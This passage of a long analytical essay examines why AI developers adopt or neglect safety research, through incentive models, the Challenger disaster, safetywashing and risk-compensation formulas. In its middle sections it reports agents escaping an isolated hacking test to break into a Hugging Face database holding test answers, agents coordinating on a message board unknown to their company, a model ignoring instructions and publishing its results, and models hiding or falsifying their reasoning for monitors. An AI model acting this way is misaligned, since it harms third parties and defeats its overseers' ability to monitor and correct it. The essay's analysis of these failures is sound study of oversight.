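None of these percentages is a forecast, since no one can measure $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies. The model also leaves out time. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, its teams make a single choice and can't observe and respond to each other. This explains why information is harmful in one model and mostly helpful in the other. Teams in Armstrong and his co-authors' model learn how strong their rivals are, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has stopped. A government that wants disclosure could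 therefore ask companies to reveal whether they have kept to a limit, but not how far ahead they are.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another of the model's assumptions, that a disaster hits every firm equally. This fits human extinction better than an accident that ruins one company's reputation. The risk of such an accident gives each firm more reason to be careful than the model implies. The model also ignores losses to anyone outside the race, and counting them would further strengthen the case for caution. Finally, it assumes that safety always slows a team down, although some safety work has made products better.

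### Safety work that sells

If incentives decide which research gets used, research that improves a product should reach practice fastest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind today's chatbots, began partly as safety research. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that people find hard to write down. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons in which a person chose which of two short clips looked better.

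In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In the same announcement, it made such models the default for its paying customers. ChatGPT followed in November, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were also using human feedback to train their assistants.

OpenAI adopted the method without delay once it could show that customers would like the results. The method took four and a half years to get from the 2017 paper to a default product, while sycophancy tests took less than three to get from the 2022 measurements to GPT-5. Those totals go against the prediction, but the method's total includes the time before it was commercially useful. The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and video games, and nobody could have sold the result.

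The immaturity explanation fits that history just as well, because the method became reliable and profitable at about the same time. A better comparison is between human feedback and the tests for sycophancy, its known side effect. By late 2023 every major chatbot used human feedback training, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test until after April 2025, even though free public ones existed. Both the method and the tests were technically ready, but only the method clearly helped sell the product. This evidence covers one method at a handful of companies, but it supports the incentive explanation more directly than the dates do.

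### Training without the live internet

Isolating a risky AI system is an old idea. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, and found that even an oracle posed considerable challenges. Companies later built agents, which are valuable because they act, so isolating them sacrifices more of their usefulness. OpenAI accepts that live internet access helps models learn to browse, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

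As a compromise, developers could let agents practise on stored copies of websites. *How much do frontier LLMs code and browse while in training*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, already mentions offline hosting as a known option. It asks whether the big laboratories used it or just connected their models to a browser, which outsiders had no way to tell.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The database held answers to the test. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse, and one of the models was unreleased. OpenAI had acted on the idea of isolation, but its isolation failed.

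OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, as OpenAI staff later explained, agents had worked together for months before the attack and left each other notes on a message board the company didn't know about. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored agents closely, but only in its "highest risk workloads". A company that weighs the cost of monitoring against its own expected losses would also closely monitor only the workloads it considers riskiest, and could be badly wrong about which ones those are.

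No law required OpenAI to prevent any of this. Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator quoted in Transformer, thought the break-in might not even count as a reportable incident under the three state laws.

OpenAI responded by suspending research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restoring them one workload at a time. In August it wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even so, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI paused training again and resumed it on 1 October with live internet access barred, a policy it announced on 23 October. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

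OpenAI's agents now train in a closed environment with a large collection of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the ban on internet access will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". According to the article, OpenAI did not explain what those improvements would look like, and there is no published threshold for ending the ban.

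This sequence fits the incentive explanation well. Isolation had been proposed 14 years earlier, and OpenAI adopted the stricter form after its own models had caused it public embarrassment and weeks of lost work. But the incidents also changed what OpenAI knew. Before July it could reasonably have believed that its test environments would contain its models, and it later had agents attack its defences and found flaws nobody had known about. In the cost comparison, $L_d$ and the company's estimate of $\Delta p$ rose together, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

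Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The two close competitors thus accepted a similar disadvantage without a binding agreement. That would be odd in a strict prisoner's dilemma, although both companies had recently suffered similar incidents and faced a White House directive to secure their systems.

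OpenAI had also taken one precaution that is harder to explain by outside pressure. After an unreleased model ignored instructions and published its test results online, the company withdrew it from internal use until staff had improved the safeguards. One employee said this came "at expense to internal acceleration". Defenders of the incentive explanation can answer that a disobedient model is bad for business, which may be true, but if every precaution that slows a company down counts as self-interest, no evidence could count against their explanation. OpenAI did wait at least ten weeks before telling the public.

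Other developers also had gaps in their practices. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit co-founded by Steven Adler, graded five companies on practices such as containment and monitoring. La Nación reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F.

### Was it really so easy to prevent?

Before an accident, a developer faces a long list of plausible safeguards and can't tell which one it will need, even though the answer is obvious afterward. Fifty safeguards at the hypothetical price of 40 million dollars a year each would cost 2 billion dollars a year. The same objection applies to the Singapore group's statement about preventable incidents, because those incidents had already happened.

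An OpenAI security engineer made a practical version of this reply when people kept asking him why the company didn't just disconnect its models. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), he said that training runs need many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments involved. Adler, though he has often criticised OpenAI, thought that fully separating data centres from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, and that the safety benefit might not justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

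These are good reasons to think isolation was burdensome, and they make it unfair to treat the Hugging Face break-in as simple carelessness. They are a weaker defence of waiting until October. Isolation limits the damage from many different failures, including ones nobody has thought of, so it was not just one obscure item among fifty. OpenAI also found a less burdensome form than the one Adler described, and now considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. It restarted training with this form of isolation 11 days after the September incident, although it had been rebuilding its security since July and may have started on the stored web pages earlier.

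Nobody outside OpenAI knows yet whether models trained on stored pages will browse as well as models trained on the live web. If they don't, and a competitor goes back to live training, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to decide that its safeguards have improved enough for it to do the same.

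## The view that organisations cannot act on what their staff know

In the organisational explanation, one person in a company finds a fault and another sets the launch date. The person who sets the date may hear about the fault late, in summary or not at all. The cost comparison behind the incentive explanation leaves this out, because it assumes that a company is like one person who knows the risks and weighs them.

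If organisations cannot act on what their staff know, a company will sometimes release a product with a fault that would have cost less to fix than to leave in. Incentives alone would not explain such a release, and larger fines would help only if they pushed the company to reorganise. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o may be an example, since the company gained little from a release that it had to withdraw within days.

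### Two communities

In the 1970s Nathan Caplan, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues interviewed 204 senior officials of the US federal government about how they used social science. Caplan's *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979) argues that researchers and policymakers live in separate worlds, with different values, languages and rewards. Researchers earn respect by publishing something new and being careful about its limits. Officials must decide by a deadline and defend the decision afterwards, so a careful paper on a slightly different question is of little use to them.

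Caplan's account partly applies to AI companies. A product manager who reads that five assistants flatter their users still doesn't know whether to delay a launch. If the account were a full explanation, the remedy would be people who understand both research and product decisions and can turn results into recommendations. But frontier developers are much less divided than universities and governments. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both trained as scientists, and safety researchers share offices and chat channels with the people who ship the product. Even when the two groups understand each other, they can still launch a product that some of them believe is dangerous.

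### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission under William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. At ignition the pressure bent the metal and opened a small gap in the joint. The O-rings had to spring back quickly to fill it, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

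Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA, had known for years about trouble with the joint. They found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, they found soot where hot gas had blown past the main seal. That July the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the joint could cost lives. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, then waived it for every flight up to Challenger.

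Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) on the night before the launch, and Thiokol's engineers calculated that the joints would be below 30°F. In a conference call with Marshall that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the joints colder than 53°F. Mulloy objected that the company was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

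Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the dispute.

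The engineers were right, but they had not made their case well. They had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of the worst of those had launched at 75°F, which made temperature look irrelevant. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all fall among the seven damaged ones is

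$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.003$$

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. Still, NASA and Thiokol had all of these records before the launch, and nobody had put them on one chart.

### How a fault becomes normal

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records again for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers who broke the rules under pressure to launch. Instead, she found that they had largely followed them. Her explanation was the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to accept results that its own standards once ruled out:

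1. Engineers see something the design doesn't allow, such as an eroded seal.
2. They analyse it and find a reason to consider it safe, such as the second ring behind the first.
3. They record it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flies and comes home.
4. They compare the next, slightly worse result with that flight instead of with the original design.

None of these steps requires anyone to lie or be careless. By January 1986 the usual burden of proof had reversed, and Boisjoly had to prove that the launch was unsafe when Marshall should have had to prove that it was safe. Vaughan also described *structural secrecy*, in which the division of work left each level of management with a shorter and more reassuring summary than the level below had.

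Vaughan's account fits the five years before the launch better than it fits the last evening, when the engineers did object and managers who understood the objection overruled them, much as the commission described. But her history counts against the idea that giving engineers a veto would be enough, because Thiokol's engineers had helped to approve the earlier flights.

AI developers can slip in the same way. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI's milder but still sycophantic March version came to be accepted as normal. A rule that each version must score no worse than the last can still allow a gradual decline if testers ignore small differences as noise. If they tolerate a 5% worse score at each of five updates, the final version can score 28% worse than the original ($1.05^5 \approx 1.28$). Testers can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

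### Staff whose job is to find problems

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), which predates the current generation of models, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 "responsible AI" practitioners, who look for harms such as bias in their employers' products. The researchers found that companies mostly reacted to problems after bad publicity, that it was often unclear who was accountable for a decision, and that the usual performance measures gave people little credit for responsible AI work.

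Sanna Ali and colleagues found more specific obstacles in 25 interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Product teams organised their work around launches, so concerns that might delay a launch were unwelcome. Ethical problems were also hard to quantify in companies that rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations cut staff off from colleagues whose trust they had earned. As a result, anyone who raised a problem took a considerable personal risk.

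These samples are small, and the people in them dealt mostly with ethics in ordinary products and had an obvious reason to think their work deserved more authority. Constant reorganisation is an obstacle that outsiders can check more easily, and OpenAI is a good example. In May 2024 the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, when the team's leader, Jan Leike, left. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the team reportedly never got the computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August (Fortune,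 2024).

According to a timeline in Gizmodo, Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left later that year. A researcher with a concern in 2026 was therefore probably taking it to a different manager from the year before. These changes don't prove that OpenAI neglected safety, since the whole company was growing and reorganising in those years and it moved much of this work to other teams.

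### Who can say no

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators, some of which concern who makes decisions. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Each expert covered only some areas and decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The other five received a D− or an F.

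The comments on decision-making are more useful than the grades. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can override it. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI for deciding about deployment when a model crosses a threshold. It also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages staff from raising concerns outside the company. It reported that four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

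The institute relied mainly on what companies disclose and acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Google DeepMind may have a clear internal rule that it hasn't published. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect agreement with the institute's politics.

There is a reasonable case for letting executives override their safety advisers, because tests give false alarms and somebody has to be responsible for the final decision. An override does much less damage if the executive has to explain it in writing to the board or the public than if nobody else learns of it.

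### Resignations and warnings in 2026

In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic and was lead author on the 2023 sycophancy paper. In his farewell letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not say which actions he meant.

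Departures like these are poor evidence when counted together, because people leave for different reasons. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over how the company had handled its deal with the Pentagon. Her complaint was about governance and did not involve an ignored research finding.

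David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, had led the drafting of its current frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy to catch human mistakes. The newsletter thezvi quotes him as saying that in three and a half years he never knowingly met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

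Robinson's criticism only partly supports the organisational explanation. If OpenAI never hired people who knew how to run a dangerous operation, some of the missing knowledge was outside the company. He also told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a scientific problem nobody knows how to solve, which is close to the immaturity explanation. His complaint about culture fits Vaughan's history better. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* describes his objection to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Under that practice, every launch that goes reasonably well becomes a reason to handle the next one the same way.

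Other insiders disagreed about how much of this was new or wrong. Joshua Achiam, who had recently left OpenAI, said the core of Robinson's criticism was correct but thought the company's practices had been good enough for the models of a year earlier. Brundage regretted having helped to popularise iterative deployment, because companies had used it to excuse releasing products they knew were flawed. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a great success, and that if further scaling is now too dangerous, people will have learned this through iterative deployment.

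OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The same article reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The company may have had good grounds, but other employees will probably think harder before sharing a concern with outsiders.

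By late November, the worries had spread well beyond a few people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside both companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers also reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff feared that executives would put profit first.

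Anonymous sources can't show how common a view is, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. The employees also feared a decision that executives had not yet made. The models were still unreleased, which was at least part of what the employees wanted. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

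### Would a veto survive its first use?

Suppose that a company gives its head of safety the power to halt a launch. The executives expect a particular halt to cost the company $H$, and overruling or dismissing the head of safety would cost it $R$ in resignations, lawsuits and bad press. If they care only about the company's interests, they will respect the halt only when

$$H < R$$

Suppose a delay costs 5 million dollars a day and dismissal costs 100 million. The executives will tolerate a halt they expect to last less than 20 days and overrule a longer one. A sensible head of safety knows this and may not order the longer halt, so the veto can fail without anyone noticing.

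Better organisation can therefore do a lot where caution requires little sacrifice. Most companies would readily tolerate a two-week delay to repair a flattering chatbot, and somebody with clear authority could probably have held back the April 2025 update. Where caution could make a company lose its lead, authority lasts only if something outside the executives' control keeps $R$ high.

The aftermath of Challenger offers evidence for and against this view. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the commission about the conference call. When members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, the company reversed the demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. NASA set up a new safety office, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that shuttle safety staff still depended largely on the shuttle programme for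 funding, which weakened their independence.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal authority when it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He did, most of the board left, and more business-minded members replaced them, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not cite a safety finding, so this wasn't a direct test of a safety veto. But it showed that employees can force a board to reverse a decision if nearly all of them threaten to leave at once. Those who have resigned over safety have mostly left one at a time, and each departure leaves one fewer person inside to object.

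The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are evidence that their leaders will sometimes accept delay, but in those cases the leaders agreed to stop. Stronger evidence would be a case where a safety officer blocked a launch that executives wanted, with a competitor about to release first, and still had the job a year later.

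## The view that converting findings too early does harm

A safety officer with authority could still do damage by enforcing a bad rule. Supporters of this view therefore think it can be wise to leave a finding unused until researchers understand it better. They give three reasons. A weak test may persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise have doubted (false assurance). Developers may treat a safeguard as permission to build something riskier (risk compensation). And costly safeguards may slow down only the developers who were already careful (uneven adoption).

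### A test that everyone passes

Suppose one model in five is dangerous. Every safe model passes a certain test, but so do 90% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.18$$

A pass should lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 18%. Whether the test does harm depends on what people would have done without it. If a company would have released every model anyway, the test does some good by stopping one dangerous release in ten. If a regulator would have blocked models with a 20% chance of being dangerous but takes a pass as proof of safety, the test leads it to approve some dangerous models.

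Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that people have trusted AI safety claims more than the tools behind them justify. Developers train a model on human preferences, have red teams look for the gaps, and repeat. This can't guarantee safety, because raters are inconsistent, the preference model can learn the wrong pattern from their choices, and testers can't try every input. Even a simple computer program has more possible paths than anyone can check. Users also find prompts that get around the training, and further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo it. Spelda and Stritecky think the claims became acceptable because companies were visibly doing something about the risk. They point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave red-teaming an official role until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

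The technical half of this argument is stronger than the political half. The order required some developers to report their red-team results to the government, but reporting results does not certify that a model is safe. The order also didn't replace a stricter federal rule for frontier models, so it is hard to show that officials would have demanded more without red-teaming. Aircraft and medicines don't come with guarantees either. Spelda and Stritecky want developers to keep testing, but with a wider range of people taking part. They also suggest small models built for one field, which testers could cover more fully.

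### Safetywashing

A reliable test can also give false assurance if it measures the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could raise its safety scores by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

To check this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order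 is the same and −1 if it is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
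| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as well as a typical capability test did. Small changes in a benchmark could greatly change its correlation with capability. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the correlation was −0.37 when the text left the answer open and 0.77 when the text supplied it. The second version mainly tests reading, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety measure.

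An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that stops repeating medical myths is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But a high correlation makes the score poor evidence of any separate effort on safety, and poor grounds for relaxing other precautions. Several of the 26 models came from the same families, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

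In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic, but OpenAI then trained GPT-5 against sycophancy and reported much lower scores than for GPT-4o. The earlier correlation reflected what developers had neglected until then, and it changed once one of them used the measure. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. This takes little work and would let a regulator reject the worst benchmarks before writing a rule around them.

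### Spending safety on speed

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. This kind of risk compensation can undermine well-tested safeguards as well as premature rules. Human feedback training may be an example in AI. It made chatbots more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

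Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. A version of their trade-off with explicit formulas comes from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer divides its computing power between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$):

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

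Here $p$ is a developer's performance, and its chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are $s$ to one, so $s = 9$ means a 10% risk of disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly they respond to more computing power. The *safety tax* depends on $\theta$, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

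Better safety research raises $A$. Suppose it multiplies $A$ by $g$, and the developer responds by multiplying its performance by $m$ while spending the same on safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of $g/m^{\theta}$, so risk rises if

$$m^{\theta} > g$$

Take a developer with a 10% risk, $\theta = 1$, and a discovery that doubles $A$:

| Developer's response | Odds of avoiding disaster | Risk |
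|---|---|---|
| Same performance | 18 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 50% more performance | 12 to 1 | 7.7% |
| Twice the performance | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Three times the performance | 6 to 1 | 14.3% |

The algebra shows how large a response would cancel the benefit, but it doesn't predict the actual response. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can erase the whole benefit of a breakthrough. In Trager and colleagues' model, however, total risk rises only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". If developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, they can't respond to better safety by pushing it further, so the risk falls.

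Making aircraft safer at first led to more crashes. Early aircraft were too dangerous to sell tickets for, so hardly anyone died in them, and people began to fly only as they became safer. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because there was only so much to gain from using them to fly faster or more carelessly instead.

A model with a single developer shows the same pattern. Suppose the developer chooses a capability level $C$, survives with probability $e^{-C/S}$, where $S$ is the amount of safety work, and earns $C + 1$ if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. Its best choice is $C = S - 1$. With $S = 1$ it builds nothing and takes no risk. With $S = 2$ it takes a 39% risk, and with $S = 4$ a 53% risk. But if capability can't go above 3, further safety work reduces the risk, to 22% at $S = 12$ and 10% at $S = 30$. The early increase in risk depends on assuming that the developer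 would have built nothing without the safety work, which isn't true of companies already racing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled how much three racing companies would offset better safety research by speeding up. In the starting scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower this to 63% if no company changed speed. In the model, the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tested, the companies' response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from company behaviour, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show that most of the benefit can remain even when companies have a strong incentive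 to race.

A rule can limit compensation if it covers speed as well as safety. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast developers go.

The formulas also show a weakness in a simple rule that would require developers to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety. Suppose both kinds of work grow with the square root of computing power ($\alpha = \beta = 0.5$) and $\theta = 1.5$. A developer that quadruples the computing power for both multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by $4^{0.5 - 0.75} \approx 0.71$, so a 10% risk becomes almost 14% even though the developer obeyed the rule. With $\theta = 0.5$, the risk would fall to about 7%. Nobody knows $\theta$ for frontier models, which is a good reason to base the rule on measured results instead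 of computing power.

All of this assumes that developers trade safety against usefulness consistently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this as a fair description of a reasonable developer in a hurry, and points out that capability research can then increase the budget for safety. The model works poorly where politics decides what is feasible, because lost usefulness is then important but may not be most of what matters.

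### When only the careful comply

The uneven-adoption argument concerns safeguards that no one is obliged to use. Some people in the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, build it on four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and their models help with the research.
2. Cautious developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
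3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without enforcement, cautious developers adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

If all four conditions hold, each burdensome new safeguard slows the cautious developers, the reckless ones pull ahead, and their lead compounds. Good safety research would then make a reckless developer more likely to build the most powerful system.

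The second premise is the weakest. Safety tests do use computing power, and repairing a model that fails them takes time. Caution can also lose a company customers. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars federal contractors from using its products. But human feedback training made models both safer and easier to sell, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allows for designs that improve safety and performance together. It recommends measuring each trade-off under conditions close to real use, which would give an estimate for each safeguard in place of a general premise. Recklessness can cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks of training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. So far the leading companies have had similarly capable models despite their differences over safety.

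The fourth premise is probably true, but the argument holds only if the difference in adoption is large. Guidelight's grades, which ranged from C+ to F, suggest that practices vary widely. But Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models' internet access within weeks of each other without any law requiring it.

The first premise also leaves out how developers react to falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop safely or unsafely. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Company boards may not behave like volunteers in a game, but the result suggests that a cautious developer might abandon its safeguards before it dropped out of the race. That would reduce the reckless developer's lead but make the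 race as a whole more dangerous.

In Gan's model, restraint by one company helps. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for the group, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three to that level would cut the risk to 6%. But Gan's companies are identical, so none is unusually reckless. Protecting the careful developer's lead isn't a dependable solution either. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power for a *somewhat* more safety-conscious developer often makes the race less safe, because its rival cuts corners to keep up.

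Even if all four premises are true, they are a reason to make a safeguard compulsory for everyone soon after the careful developers adopt it, not a reason to wait.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early rules reply that people can revise weak tests. OpenAI, for example, added tests for emotional reliance to its sycophancy tests within months. But only one of the five benchmark developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed regularly updated his work, and when four leading AI companies revised their pledges to pause, they weakened them. An expiry date would at least force someone to defend a rule again.

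Using a poor test can also expose its faults. Ren and colleagues could show that ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability only because they had scores from many models. If a model passes a test and then causes the harm the test was supposed to catch, investigators know what to fix. This works only if developers keep the results and report the harm. Otherwise, a test can become a form that staff fill in, much like the surgical checklists that brought no clear benefit when Ontario required hospitals to use them.

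Waiting to turn a finding into a test or rule is safest when the product's release is also delayed, and OpenAI did not delay its GPT-4o update of April 2025. A crude test for sycophancy might have missed the problem, but it would hardly have made the release more likely, since OpenAI was already going ahead. The case for delaying a rule is much stronger when the rule would lift an existing restriction, for example by letting hospitals use a system they currently forbid.

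### Evidence that a rule did harm

Investigators would need records of decisions to show that a passed test gave false assurance. The clearest case would be one where a regulator or executive approved a system, or dropped another safeguard, because of a passed test, and the system then failed in a way the test should have caught. A failure after a pass isn't enough by itself, because the company might have released the system without any test.

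Risk compensation would show up in total harm, even if each use became safer. Suppose a rule cuts serious incidents per million tasks by 30%, and the developer then doubles the number of tasks it gives its agents. Total incidents rise by 40% ($0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$). The rule caused this increase only if the developer expanded because of it, so researchers would have to compare products that came under the rule at different times. American state laws are poorly suited to this comparison because the same companies sell the same models in every state.

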